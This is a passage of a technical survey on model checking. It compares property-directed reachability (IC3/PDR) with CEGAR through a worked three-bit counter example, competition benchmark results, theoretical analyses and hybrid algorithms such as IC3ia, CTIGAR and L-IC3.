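At the start, the only frame is F0 = {0}, which does not contain 5. PDR appends an empty frame F1, finds the bad state 5 in it, and creates the obligation (101, 1). The successor of 0 is 2, so the solver reports that 5 is unreachable in one step. The next step depends on the order in which PDR tries the literals.

If it drops b2 first, the cube covers 1 and 5, and the counter still cannot enter it from 0. Dropping b1 as well extends the cube to all the odd numbers, which still exclude 2. PDR must keep the last literal because a cube without literals would contain the initial state. It therefore adds the clause b0 = 0 to F1. It then appends F2 and can push the clause forward because b0 = 0 is the counter's inductive invariant. F1 and F2 are now equal, which completes the proof.

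If PDR drops b0 first, the cube covers 4 and 5, which the counter also cannot reach from 0 in one step. Dropping b1 extends the cube to 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the new clause is b2 = 0. The clause is correct for one step and removes 5 from F1, but it is not an invariant. After PDR appends F2, it cannot push the clause forward because 2 leads to 4.

F2 therefore still has no clauses and contains 5, which gives the obligation (101, 2). This time the solver finds a predecessor of 5 in F1, state 3, and PDR creates the obligation (011, 1). State 3 is unreachable from 0 in one step, so PDR tries to drop literals from its cube. It cannot drop b0, because the cube would then contain 0 or its successor, 2. It can drop b2 and b1, in either order, which gives the clause b0 = 0. F1 now contains only 0 and 2, neither of which leads to an odd number, so PDR adds the same clause to F2. After PDR appends F3 and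 pushes the clause forward once more, F2 and F3 are equal.

| Literal dropped first from 101 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b2 | b0 = 0 | b0 = 0 | not needed |
| b0 | b2 = 0, b0 = 0 | b0 = 0 | b0 = 0 |

The unhelpful choice adds one more frame and one more predecessor. The clause b2 = 0 stays harmlessly in F1 and is not part of the final invariant. Somenzi and Bradley work through a similar example with two state variables. If IC3 keeps one literal, the first clause completes the proof, but if it keeps the other, the same counterexample to induction returns in the next frame, and IC3 may have to examine its predecessor before finding the right clause.

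### Shorter obligations through ternary simulation

The solver returns a predecessor as a complete state, with a value for every state variable. In a circuit with 500 latches, this is a cube of 500 literals, and most of them may be irrelevant to the violation. Dropping them one at a time after blocking the cube would take hundreds of queries.

Een and colleagues shorten the cube beforehand by simulating the circuit with three values: 0, 1 and X, for "unknown". They set one latch to X and compute one step. If the X does not reach any latch that the target cube mentions, the latch's original value did not matter and its literal can be dropped. For example, an AND gate with 0 on one input outputs 0 even if the other input is X. The algorithm repeats the test for each latch. Every state in the shortened cube still leads to the target, so the chain of obligations remains a real path. The simulation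 requires no SAT query, but it does not always shorten the cube. In the counter's second run, all three bits of state 3 affect the next state, so none of their literals can be dropped.

### What made it fast

Een and colleagues compared their program with IC3 and with interpolation-based model checking, until then the strongest method for circuits at the bit level. They used 274 difficult problems from industrial partners and allowed ten minutes for each.

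| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PDR | 38 |
| PDR with IC3's more thorough search for literals to drop | 37 |
| IC3 | 21 |
| PDR without ternary simulation | 11 |
| Interpolation | 11 |

PDR failed to solve four problems that IC3 solved. On the public problems from the 2010 competition, PDR solved 723 and interpolation solved 656. Most of the difference was in proofs of safety, where PDR completed 420 and interpolation 362. PDR found 303 violations, compared with 294 for interpolation.

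Ternary simulation contributed a great deal. Relative induction, which Bradley had presented as central, contributed less than one might expect. Without the term ¬s, PDR still solved 704 of the public problems. In a similar test by Bradley, a quicker procedure that did not require inductive clauses solved 31 fewer problems than the full version. Relative induction helped in both tests, but the frames and literal dropping would have beaten interpolation even without it.

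Een and colleagues attribute the method's strength to how it limits the solver. An interpolation-based checker gives the solver several transitions at once, and the solver may base its proof on any facts along that path. If the resulting abstraction is too coarse, the checker usually starts again with a longer path. PDR uses the facts in one frame while they are sufficient, and goes back to an earlier frame only when a query shows that they are not. It then adds a clause and keeps the clauses it already has.

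PDR also spends most of its time keeping those facts short. Een and colleagues attribute about 80% of the runtime to removing literals. Their more detailed breakdown, from a handful of runs, differs slightly. Blocking cubes took about 80%, most of it for removing literals, and pushing clauses forward took the other 20%. An interpolation-based checker has no comparable step and must use whatever proof the solver produces.

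The order in which literals were tried mattered a lot in the counter, but this is hard to turn into a general rule. Bradley found that a fixed, arbitrary order gave poor results, so IC3 gives preference to literals relevant to many waiting obligations. Een and colleagues tested this rule, its reverse and a fixed order, and saw no difference. Ternary simulation had already shortened their cubes, which may be why the order mattered less.

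Pushing clauses forward is necessary to detect that two frames coincide, but in another of their experiments, switching it off was also disastrous for the search itself. Performance almost recovered when the program instead deleted, after each round, all the clauses that the proof for the last frame did not need. Much of the benefit of pushing therefore comes from removing redundant clauses, which would otherwise slow down every later query.

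### Clauses over state variables

PDR can only learn clauses about the state variables. Een and colleagues call this a possible drawback, but add that it also makes generalisation efficient, since the algorithm only has to decide which literals to drop. The restriction is a problem when an invariant is simple but has no short description in clauses. For example, if the number of 1s among 20 latches in a circuit is always even, expressing this fact takes 2^19 clauses over those latches, more than half a million, because each clause can exclude only one forbidden combination. If a gate inside the circuit already computes the parity, one literal about its output would be enough.

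Some later versions of PDR can therefore use such internal signals in clauses. In *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this extension in their tool, rIC3. With it, rIC3 solved 12 problems that none of its other configurations could, but the total fell from 606 to 564 out of 840. The extra variables add literals to each cube, so the extension is useful mainly as one of several configurations run in parallel.

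### rIC3 and the hardware competition

The 840 problems came from the competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2024. With one processor thread and an hour for each problem, rIC3 solved 606. The IC3 engine of nuXmv, an established model checker, solved 533. The PDR engine in ABC, the Berkeley group's verification system, solved 516, and Bradley's reference implementation solved 486.

Part of the lead comes from a SAT solver that Su and colleagues built for PDR. PDR's queries typically take milliseconds, so overheads that are negligible in a long search become significant. The solver considers only the part of the circuit relevant to the current query and can add temporary clauses without restarting. When they replaced it with MiniSat, a widely used general solver, the total fell to 564.

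rIC3 also varies how hard it works at dropping literals. If a state outside the enlarged cube leads into it, the basic procedure puts the literal back. A more thorough procedure first tries to show that this obstructing state is itself unreachable, and a still more thorough one does the same for its predecessors. rIC3 begins with the basic procedure and moves to the others only for states that it has repeatedly failed to block. This solved 606 problems, compared with 590 when it used the middle procedure throughout. The gain is smaller than the one from the specialised solver, but Een and colleagues had found no benefit at all from the extra effort that IC3 put into generalisation, so later procedures may have made better use of the time.

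rIC3 won two of the four tracks in the most recent Hardware Model Checking Competition, held in October 2025, and had also won two tracks the year before. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that rIC3 solved 274 of 330 problems in the main track for circuits described bit by bit. In the track for designs described with whole words of bits, it solved 267 of 330 by first translating them into individual bits. The organisers had removed problems that every entrant could solve within ten seconds. They also ran a 2020 version of ABC's Superprove, a former winner, outside the ranking, and it solved 255 problems in the bit-level track, 19 fewer than rIC3.

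These results are for complete tools running on 16 processor cores, not for PDR alone. The competition version of rIC3 described by Su and colleagues uses 11 threads for different configurations of IC3, four for bounded model checking, which searches for violations up to a given length, and one for another form of induction. PDR is the main engine, but the other methods compensate for some of its weaknesses. Translating designs into bits also has drawbacks. Su and colleagues report that rIC3 is relatively slow on designs with a lot of arithmetic and cannot handle memory arrays, which become too large when written out bit by bit. Pono, which works with whole words, won the array track, solving 165 of 310 problems.

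In the bit-level track, the organisers count a claim that a circuit is safe only if the tool supplies a certificate that a separate program accepts. PDR is well suited to this because its final frame is an inductive invariant. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that tools could produce compact certificates and that checking them added little work. In 2025, all 274 of rIC3's answers passed, while five of the 271 answers from rIC3-multi, the second-placed solver by raw score, did not.

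Researchers are still working on generalisation. In *A-IC3*, Zhou and Hu (2026) select the generalisation strategy with a contextual bandit, a learning method that chooses among several options and adjusts later choices according to how well earlier ones worked. An entry called aIC3, by Zhou, Hu and two colleagues, took part in the 2025 competition. It was the fastest tool on 130 of the 330 bit-level problems, compared with 44 for rIC3, but solved only 250 in total.

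## How the two methods differ in what they learn from a failure

Either method can verify the counter quickly if its first refinement is good. CEGAR needs only one split, by parity, and PDR needs only one clause, b0 = 0. Both proofs end with the set of even numbers, which is the counter's only inductive invariant. But a split and a clause give different kinds of information, and most of the differences between the two methods follow from this.

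### Distinctions and facts

The parity split only separates the even numbers from the odd ones, so the model checker must still search the new abstraction to find that no path crosses between them. CEGAR can add any split without proving anything, because a split is not a claim that could be false, and a poor one just makes the abstraction larger. In PDR, the clause b0 = 0 means that the counter reaches no odd number within a certain number of steps. This could be false, so PDR adds the clause only after the solver has confirmed it.

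The failures that prompt these refinements also differ. CEGAR receives a complete abstract path from an initial state to a violation. If the path is spurious, its beginning still corresponds to real runs, up to the failure state. PDR receives one state in a frame and one step from it into the cube that it is trying to block. That step and the remaining steps to the violation are real, but the system may be unable to reach the state.

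| | CEGAR, as published in 2000 | PDR |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of failure | An abstract path to a violation | A state in a frame with a step into a cube that leads to a violation |
| Test of whether it is real | Replay from the initial states forwards | Search for predecessors back to the initial states |
| Refinement | Splits a block | Adds a clause that holds for k steps |
| Kept for the next round | The blocks | The clauses and the waiting obligations |
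| Main cost | Building and searching the abstract model | Removing literals from cubes |
| Proof of safety | The reachable blocks of the last abstraction | The clauses of a frame that repeats |

For safety properties, both proofs in the last row give an inductive invariant. In PDR, it is the final frame. In CEGAR, if the model checker finds no violation in the final abstraction, it is the set of all real states whose blocks the checker reached. This set contains the initial states and no bad state, and no real step leaves it, because every real step is also an abstract one. CEGAR describes its invariant as a union of blocks, while PDR uses a conjunction of clauses, and some sets are much easier to describe in one form than in the other.

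### Whether PDR is a form of CEGAR

PDR also starts with over-approximations that are too coarse, called frames, and repairs them where a proof fails, so one could regard it as a form of CEGAR. When the solver finds a predecessor in a frame and that predecessor turns out to be unreachable, the frame was imprecise, and blocking the predecessor removes that imprecision. Een and colleagues call the frames PDR's "current abstractions".

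PDR never builds an abstract transition system like the one Clarke and colleagues derive from their function h. All of its queries use the real transition relation. Treating every state variable as a predicate would not supply the missing abstraction, even though PDR writes its clauses in terms of those variables, because each state would then have its own block and CEGAR would have nothing left to refine.

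A weaker objection is that PDR's obligations are real states with real paths to a violation. The frame may include such a state even though the system cannot reach it. Assuming the state is reachable and adding its real path to the violation gives a complete counterexample with a doubtful first half, which PDR refutes by blocking the state. The difference from CEGAR is then that PDR builds the counterexample one step at a time, starting from the end.

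The objection about vocabulary is more serious. A new predicate or a split block lets CEGAR's abstraction express something it could not express before. PDR writes every clause in the same state variables throughout, so refinement changes only which clauses it asserts.

Whether PDR is a form of CEGAR depends on how CEGAR is defined. PDR qualifies if CEGAR means any method that keeps an over-approximation, checks whether a failed proof reveals a real violation and, if not, uses the failure to tighten the over-approximation. This broad definition barely restricts how refinement works. The 2000 definition excludes PDR because it requires an abstraction function, a model built from it, and refinement by splitting one of the abstraction's blocks. An intermediate definition would require refinement to enlarge what the abstraction can express. PDR seems not to meet that requirement either, though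 theoretical work on its frames makes this less clear.

### What a frame can express

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, over-approximates a program's behaviour using a chosen family of descriptions, called an abstract domain. The interval domain, for instance, can express "x is between 0 and 6" but not "x is even". If PDR is abstract interpretation, we should be able to identify its domain.

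Rinetzky and Shoham's *Property Directed Abstract Interpretation* takes the complements of the frames, which contain the states that PDR has ruled out so far, and arranges them in order of distance from the bad states. This sequence over-approximates the real paths to a violation because it does not record which state in one set leads to which state in the next. Two operations extend the sets. One adds predecessors of states already present, as PDR does when it creates an obligation. The other adds a group of non-initial states if all their predecessors are already in the next set, as PDR does when it generalises a blocked cube.

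Rinetzky and Shoham prove that a finite series of these operations can reproduce every step of PDR, provided that no initial state is bad and that PDR keeps a single sequence of frames. They also prove that the operations can connect a bad state to an initial one if and only if the system is unsafe, so generalisation never creates a false alarm. In this account PDR abstracts backward paths, although it is usually described as a forward analysis.

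This domain is too rich to explain PDR's speed. As Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Directed Reachability as Abstract Interpretation in the Monotone Theory*, point out, it can represent any sequence of frames that meets the standard conditions. That includes the exact sets of states reachable in one step, two steps and so on, which PDR is supposed to avoid listing. Their own analysis uses an idealised algorithm, Λ-PDR, which learns every clause that PDR could have learned. Let B_k contain every state from which the system can get to a bad one within k steps. Λ-PDR computes each frame from the previous one by taking all the clauses that

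- exclude at least one state in B_k, and
- hold in every state of the previous frame and in all of their successors.

For the three-bit counter with k = 0, B_0 contains only 5. The first frame has both b2 = 0 and b0 = 0, the clauses with which the two PDR runs began, so it contains 0 and 2. The successor of 2 is 4, which violates b2 = 0, so the second frame keeps only b0 = 0. This frame contains 6, although the counter takes three steps to reach it. An admissible clause that excludes 6 must also exclude 5, and the smallest cube containing both consists of the numbers 4 to 7. The clause would therefore exclude 4, which the counter reaches in two steps. Feldman and colleagues say that 4 "protects" 6. The rule about clauses forces the frame to include states that the system has not yet reached, and in this example, including 6 completes the invariant.

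Their main theorem states that, for systems with finitely many Boolean variables, Λ-PDR's frames match, to within one position in the sequence, the successive results of the most precise abstract interpretation in a particular domain. This domain consists of the formulas expressible as a conjunction of clauses that each exclude at least one state in B_k. The frames of an ordinary PDR run with N frames also belong to this domain for k = N, and each contains every state in the corresponding Λ-PDR frame. PDR therefore over-approximates at least as much as Λ-PDR, whichever clauses it chooses.

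Feldman and colleagues construct systems with n variables on which exact forward search needs a number of rounds exponential in n, while Λ-PDR needs only polynomially many frames with a constant k. They also prove that if B_k is a single cube, Λ-PDR either finishes or finds that k is too small by frame d + 1, where d is the smallest number of cubes that can describe a certain loosened version of the transition relation. For a counter that adds 2 to even numbers and must avoid 10…01, the loosened relation is "the next number is even". One cube describes this, so the second frame is the invariant however many bits the counter has. With 32 bits, exact search would take about two billion steps. The bound limits only the number of frames, however, and computing a single frame of Λ-PDR can take a lot of computation.

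The variables in PDR's vocabulary are fixed, but B_k grows with k, and a larger B_k admits new clauses. Λ-PDR starts again with a larger k whenever a step from its current frame leads into B_k, since either the domain is too coarse or the system is unsafe. This refines an abstraction in response to a possibly spurious counterexample, so Λ-PDR would count as CEGAR under the intermediate definition. Ordinary PDR is further from that definition. Its domain grows when it adds a frame, which it does after a round succeeds, and it still responds to a failed query by adding a clause.

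Learning every available clause can be a disadvantage. One example is a counter that goes up by 1 and skips from 1…10 back to zero, so it never reaches 1…1. Λ-PDR's frames are exact for this counter, and it needs exponentially many of them. Ordinary PDR has only one state to block and keeps one clause per frame. Each frame's clause is the previous one with some literals removed. This can happen at most once per variable, so PDR always finishes within a linear number of frames.

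### Searching for a proof and a violation together

Kori, Urabe and colleagues (2022), in *The Lattice-Theoretic Essence of Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, describe PDR using a complete lattice instead of clauses and solvers. A complete lattice is an ordered collection in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For a transition system, the elements are sets of states, ordered by inclusion. Let F(S) be the initial states together with all successors of states in S. The least fixed point of F, written μF, is the set of reachable states, and the system is safe if μF ≤ α, where α is the set of states that are not bad.

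Two classical theorems apply if F is ω-continuous, which means that it preserves the limits of increasing sequences:

- μF ≤ α if and only if some x satisfies F(x) ≤ x ≤ α (from the Knaster–Tarski theorem).
- μF ≰ α if and only if, for some n, there is an x ≤ Fⁿ(⊥) with x ≰ α (from Kleene's theorem).

Here ⊥ is the smallest element, which for sets of states is the empty set. An x of the first kind is an inductive invariant, and PDR builds part of one in its frames. An x of the second kind is a set of states reachable in a bounded number of steps that includes a bad state, and PDR builds part of one in its obligations. Kori and colleagues see the essence of PDR in how each search supplies guesses for the other. An obligation helps choose which clause to try, and the frames limit which predecessors are worth pursuing.

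Kori and colleagues prove that the half that builds frames never certifies a false property. If the property is true, some series of choices leads this half to a proof. To guarantee that every series does, they assume that the lattice has no infinite decreasing chain and no infinite strictly increasing chain below α. Every finite circuit meets these conditions, but systems with probabilities may not. Because the theory does not depend on Boolean states, they also derived versions of PDR for Markov decision processes, in which steps combine choice and chance. *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis* (Kori, Ascari and colleagues, 2023) added two more algorithms, one of which uses over-approximations of both the forward and the backward transition relation.

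In CEGAR, the unions of blocks also form a lattice, and the model checker computes a least fixed point in it. If this fixed point contains a bad state and the counterexample is spurious, CEGAR splits a block to get a larger lattice, and the model checker starts again from the bottom. PDR, by contrast, can use any set of states from the beginning and moves its frames down towards a proof.

### How many queries an invariant needs

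PDR's success depends on how it generalises from a blocked state, which it does by dropping literals. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) proves that no rule for dropping them always works well. The proof covers algorithms that know the initial and bad states but can examine the transition relation only through Hoare queries. A Hoare query checks whether every step from a state satisfying α ends in a state satisfying β, and PDR's solver calls are Hoare queries.

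The theorem concerns deciding whether a system with n Boolean variables has an invariant with at most polynomially many clauses. In the worst case, every algorithm of this kind needs a number of queries exponential in n, even with unlimited computing time between queries, so the obstacle is a lack of information.

The proof uses systems that test a hidden formula φ with two inputs, y and x, of m bits each. Each system tries every x for each y in turn, and it is safe if and only if some y makes φ true for all x. When the answer to a query is "no", the evidence is a single step, which depends on the value of φ for at most one pair (y, x). Feldman and colleagues follow the run in which the answer is "no" whenever that is consistent with the earlier answers. After fewer than 2^m queries, at least one y appears in none of these pairs, so φ could still be true for that y and every x. Every y also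 has some x not yet tested with it, so φ could instead be false at least once for each y. The same answers therefore fit both a safe system and an unsafe one.

The bound also holds for algorithms that obtain interpolants from paths of polynomial length. It does not cover algorithms that read the system's description, as the original CEGAR does when it takes conditions from the program text. But reading the description cannot make the problem easy in general, because even with the full description, deciding whether a short invariant exists is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems an NP algorithm could solve if it could call a perfect SAT solver.

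A second theorem in the same paper helps explain PDR's success. Some algorithms for finding invariants, such as those in the ICE learning framework, propose a complete candidate, receive a counterexample to induction and then propose another. PDR can instead test one clause against a frame. Feldman and colleagues describe a class of systems for which PDR with a single frame needs only polynomially many queries, while every algorithm that tests only complete candidates needs exponentially many.

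The class is rather special. Apart from one unsafe system of each size, its members have an invariant with a linear number of clauses in which every literal is negated, and they allow every step that this invariant permits. All their reachable states are therefore one step from the start, so one frame is enough. The lower bound also assumes the least helpful choice of counterexamples. The result does not show that PDR is better than CEGAR, because CEGAR does more than test complete candidates. To build its abstraction, it checks whether a step leads from one block into another, which is a Hoare query with different formulas as precondition and postcondition.

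General guarantees of good performance are rarer. *Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (Feldman and Shoham, 2022) presents an interpolation-based algorithm with a proven limit on the number of SAT calls. This guarantee requires certain conditions on reachability and an invariant that is short both as a conjunction of clauses and as a disjunction of cubes.

### Systems that suit only one of them

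The original CEGAR does badly when a proof needs a small fact about every part of a system. Suppose n bits form a ring, each recording whether its position holds a token, and every step moves all tokens one place around the ring. Initially, no two neighbouring positions both hold tokens, and a state is bad if positions 1 and 2 both hold tokens. PDR blocks that pair, finds that it could only have come from positions n and 1, and continues around the ring. The finished proof has n clauses with two literals each.

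An abstraction that keeps or drops whole bits has no such shortcut. If it drops even one bit, a token can appear at the next position at any time, so two tokens can appear one after the other and travel as neighbours to positions 1 and 2. CEGAR therefore has to restore every bit, which gives back the original system. Predicate-based versions can avoid this with n predicates of the form "these two neighbours both hold tokens", all of which stay false throughout the search.

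PDR does badly when the invariant has no short description in clauses, as with the parity of 20 latches. Suppose the latches start at 0, each step flips any two of them, and the only bad state has a 1 in the first latch and 0 elsewhere. The system can reach every state with an even number of 1s, and every state with an odd number can reach the bad one, so even parity is the only invariant that excludes the bad state. PDR therefore has to learn 2^19 clauses, one for each state with an odd number of 1s, much as CEGAR does when it splits off states one by one.

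CEGAR could finish this proof with one predicate for parity, if its refinement procedure found that predicate. The original version, which treats each latch separately, would probably restore all 20. Its model checker could still search the full system, because it stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, and a diagram for the even states needs only about two nodes per latch.

Another such case, studied by Seufert and Scholl in 2017 and discussed in Feldman and colleagues' paper on abstract interpretation, is a pair of n-bit counters that run in step. Here PDR needs exponentially many SAT calls because the only invariant in clause form is exponentially long. An enhanced version of PDR that runs in the opposite direction, from the bad states towards the initial ones, finishes in one frame.

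## Combined methods and measured comparisons

By 2012, researchers were combining CEGAR, which can add distinctions that its abstraction lacks, with PDR, which can prove facts one step at a time and keep them. One reason was that the original PDR handles only systems with finitely many Boolean variables. Replacing its SAT solver with an SMT solver allows unbounded integers and real numbers, but the solver then returns individual predecessor states, such as x = 7, y = 12, and blocking each one removes only a single point from an infinite space. Early extensions expanded these points into larger sets, using techniques that worked for only one kind of arithmetic.

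### PDR over predicates

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues avoid such techniques in *Infinite-state Invariant Checking with IC3 and Predicate Abstraction* by running PDR over a set of predicates. Their algorithm, IC3ia, treats each predicate as a Boolean variable and writes all cubes and clauses in these variables. A fixed set of predicates allows only finitely many cubes, so PDR either completes a proof or finds an abstract path to a violation.

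PDR also needs to know which abstract steps are possible. Computing the whole abstract transition relation in advance often becomes impractical with a few dozen predicates. IC3ia never computes it and instead describes an abstract step inside each query. To find out whether a step from frame F can enter a cube s from outside, it asks the solver for four real states w, x, y and z such that

- w is in F but not in s,
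- w and x agree on every predicate,
- the system has a real transition from x to y,
- y and z agree on every predicate, and z is in s.

Switching from w to x and from y to z has the same effect as merging states that agree on all predicates, so the result is the existential abstraction of CEGAR. The solver computes only the part of this abstraction needed for the query.

A chain of obligations that reaches an initial state is now an abstract path and may be spurious, so IC3ia uses the solver to check whether a real run can follow the whole path. If none can, it computes interpolants along the path and adds every elementary condition in them as a new predicate. IC3ia takes the frames, obligations, dropping of literals and pushing of clauses from PDR, and the predicates, the test of a complete path and the refinement from CEGAR.

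IC3ia keeps all its clauses after a refinement. New predicates can only remove steps from the abstraction, so if no abstract step led from a frame into an excluded cube before, none does afterwards.

For the counter, the initial condition and the property supply the predicates x = 0 and x = 5, which divide the states into three blocks: {0}, {5} and the other six numbers. The only successor of 0 is 2, so IC3ia adds the clause x ≠ 5 to F1. It then finds an abstract path from 0 through the large block to 5, because 0 leads to 2 and 3 leads to 5, but no real run follows this path. As in CEGAR, the next step depends on the interpolant. With b0 = 0, PDR can exclude all odd numbers and finish, whereas x ≠ 3 leads to another refinement.

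Cimatti and colleagues work through an example with infinitely many states. Two integers c and d start at 0, and each step adds the old d to c and 1 to d. The property is that c is greater than d whenever d is greater than 3. In the first spurious path, d exceeds 3 after two steps. The abstraction allows this because it does not distinguish d = 1 from d = 3, so the refinement adds the predicate d ≤ 2. IC3ia finds an inductive invariant of seven clauses after four refinements. IC3ia is not guaranteed to finish on such systems in general, but it does finish if it reaches a set of predicates sufficient for a proof.

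### Refining after a single step

IC3ia refines only when it has a complete abstract path. Birgmeier, Bradley and Weissenbacher (2014), in *Counterexample to Induction-Guided Abstraction-Refinement (CTIGAR)*, refine on individual counterexamples to induction. For each such state s, CTIGAR also forms an abstract cube ŝ from the predicates' values in s. The cube usually covers many other states, and this can cause two problems:

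- In a lifting failure, s leads to the target, but some other state in ŝ does not, even with the same inputs.
- In a consecution failure, the solver can show that no step from the previous frame enters s, but it cannot show this for ŝ.

Either failure concerns one transition, so CTIGAR computes an interpolant for that transition alone and adds it to the predicates. CTIGAR takes its search from PDR, including the focus on single states and steps. It takes the predicates and the idea of refining them when they are too coarse from CEGAR, but does not need CEGAR's full counterexample.

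The two failures can produce very different predicates. In the counter, s is 3 and ŝ is the block of six numbers. Lifting fails because 2 is also in the block and leads to 4. An interpolant for this failure must contain 3 and may contain only states that lead to 5, so it has to be x = 3. Consecution fails because 0 leads to 2. An interpolant for this failure must contain 2 and exclude 3, so it can be "x is even". Predicates from consecution failures are closer to invariants because they are based on why the system does not reach a state, whereas those from lifting failures are based on why a state leads to a violation.

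Refinement based on consecution did slightly better in the experiments. Birgmeier and colleagues tested eight configurations on 110 small C programs, all of them safe. The four that refined with consecution interpolants solved between 86 and 92 programs, and the four that used lifting interpolants solved between 83 and 87.

CTIGAR can also ignore a failure and continue. Its lazy configurations allowed up to three spurious steps in a chain of obligations before refining, and one of these configurations achieved the best result, 92. Lifting failed in roughly 20% to 40% of attempts, but PDR could often block the cube anyway. But CTIGAR has to refine if a chain with a spurious step reaches an initial state.

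### A different abstraction for each frame

In hardware, the variables are already Boolean, and the purpose of abstraction is to leave most of them out. *Lazy Abstraction and SAT-Based Reachability in Hardware Model Checking*, by Vizel, Grumberg and Shoham, uses Kurshan's method of keeping some variables and letting the others take any value. Their algorithm, L-IC3, chooses a separate set of visible variables for each frame. PDR suits this well because each query concerns only two neighbouring frames.

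L-IC3 runs PDR's search with these abstract transition relations. A clause that no abstract step violates also holds for the real circuit, which has fewer steps. When the search finds an abstract counterexample, L-IC3 runs one round of ordinary IC3 on the real circuit, starting from the frames it already has. This either finds a real violation or strengthens the frames until they exclude every counterexample of that length. If there is no violation, L-IC3 uses the solver's proofs to identify which variables mattered at each frame and makes them visible in that frame and all later ones. It then continues with the next frame.

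L-IC3 alternates between an abstract check and a refinement, as CEGAR does, and uses different levels of detail in different places, an idea from lazy abstraction. It replaces the usual replay of one path with a round of PDR's blocking on the real circuit, so PDR performs both the abstract check and the refinement.

Vizel and colleagues implemented L-IC3 and IC3 on the same commercial platform and compared them on 122 properties of industrial designs, with a time limit of one hour per property. L-IC3 solved seven properties that IC3 could not, but failed on five that IC3 solved. L-IC3 took 55,424 seconds in total, compared with 75,558 for IC3.

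Individual results varied much more. For one property of a design with 1,247 state variables, L-IC3 never made more than 76 of them visible. It needed 238 clauses and 2.6 seconds, compared with 10,732 clauses and 432 seconds for IC3. Another property took L-IC3 1,268 seconds and IC3 262. When L-IC3 was slower, it usually spent most of its time on refinement.

### PDR inside a refinement loop

In *Property Directed Invariant Refinement for Program Verification*, Welp and Kuehlmann (2014) keep CEGAR as the outer loop and use PDR only for the refinement step. Their tool replaces every loop in a program with a loop invariant, a formula relating the variables' values before and after the loop. Each invariant starts as "true", which allows the loop to change its variables in any way. An SMT solver then searches the loop-free program for a violation. If the violation is spurious, at least one invariant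 allows a change that the real loop cannot make, and PDR strengthens that invariant.

In their example, the program copies x into y, runs two nested loops that can only increase x, and then checks that x ≥ y. The solver first proposes that the outer loop changes x from 0 to −1. Before calling PDR, the tool generalises this to any change from a non-negative to a negative number. PDR then analyses the outer loop with the inner loop replaced by its invariant. That invariant is still "true", so PDR finds a spurious path. The tool strengthens the inner invariant, then returns to the outer loop. After one more counterexample, a change from 1 to 0, PDR finds that x never ends up smaller than it began, which completes the proof.

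The tool keeps the frames for each loop between calls to PDR. As in IC3ia, later refinements only remove steps, so the clauses remain correct.

Welp and Kuehlmann tested the combination on 27 programs of up to 104 lines. It solved each in under 40 seconds. When they encoded each whole program as one transition system and gave it to the same PDR engine, only six finished within ten minutes. When they discarded the frames between calls, four programs timed out. The programs are few and small, but these comparisons change only how the tool uses the PDR engine.

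Comparisons with other tools are less clear. TreeIC3, an earlier combination of PDR and interpolation, was usually faster but gave wrong answers for eight of the 27 programs. It treated machine integers as rational numbers, which makes solving easier but leaves out effects such as overflow.

### How much the starting predicates matter

Birgmeier and colleagues also ran CPAchecker, a CEGAR-based tool that had won the second Software Verification Competition. It solved 64 of the 110 programs, compared with 83 to 92 for CTIGAR, but was usually faster on programs that both could solve. CTIGAR, however, started with the predicate x < y for every pair of program variables and with equations from a separate static analysis.

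Cimatti and colleagues later measured the effect of these predicates on the same programs. They ran the original CTIGAR tool, their own reimplementation of it, and IC3ia, each with and without the extra predicates.

| Tool | Solved without starting predicates | Solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| IC3ia | 73 | 94 |
| CTIGAR, original tool | 65 | 90 |
| CTIGAR, reimplementation | 51 | 88 |

Without the predicates, the original CTIGAR solved about as many programs as CPAchecker had in the earlier experiment. The two experiments ran on different machines, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that much of CTIGAR's lead came from the static analysis rather than from refining on single steps.

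The reimplementation and IC3ia share a platform and a solver, so they are the better pair for comparing the algorithms. IC3ia solved 22 more programs than the reimplementation without the starting predicates, but only six more with them. On the 48 programs that all three tools solved without those predicates, IC3ia needed a median of two refinements and the reimplementation nine. Each single-step refinement takes less work, but more of them were needed here. Cimatti and colleagues suggest that this is partly because CTIGAR uses a less precise abstraction. The reimplementation also left out one of the original tool's ways of finding predicates, which may explain some of the gap.

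IC3ia's results do not seem to depend on one implementation. It solved 773 of 790 programs written in Lustre, a language for control systems. A separate team's version, which was written in a different programming language and used a different solver, solved 769. Surplus predicates also did little harm. Some runs accumulated hundreds of them, but removing redundant ones did not change the number of problems solved.

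### Words and bits in hardware

*Empirical Evaluation of IC3-Based Model Checking Techniques on Verilog RTL Designs* (Goel and Sakallah, 2019) compared bit-level and word-level versions of IC3 on 535 problems, 370 of them from industry. Each tool had one processor core and up to five hours per problem.

| Tool | Level | Industrial (370) | Open-source (141) | All (535) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVR | words | 368 | 134 | 526 |
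| ABC, PDR after preprocessing | bits | 315 | 138 | 477 |
| ABC, PDR alone | bits | 308 | 137 | 466 |
| nuXmv, IC3ia | words | 232 | 133 | 389 |
| nuXmv, IC3 | bits | 228 | 134 | 385 |

The totals in the last column also include 24 small artificial problems. AVR, Goel and Sakallah's own tool, runs IC3 on an abstraction of the data operations. It replaces an operation such as addition with an unknown function whose only constraint is that equal inputs give equal results, and adds facts about the real operation when a counterexample proves spurious. For the counter, the abstraction would be unhelpful at first, because an unknown function could take 0 straight to 5. It works well when a property depends mainly on control signals and little on the numbers. Most of the industrial problems were of this type, and AVR solved most of them without refinement. On the open-source problems, whose properties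 depend more on data, it was clearly slower than ABC.

Word-level reasoning alone does not explain AVR's lead. IC3ia also reasons at the word level, but it solved only four more problems than the bit-level IC3 in the same program, nuXmv. However, IC3ia ran out of memory or reported an error on 54 problems, compared with 17 for the bit-level version, so its total may understate what the method can do.

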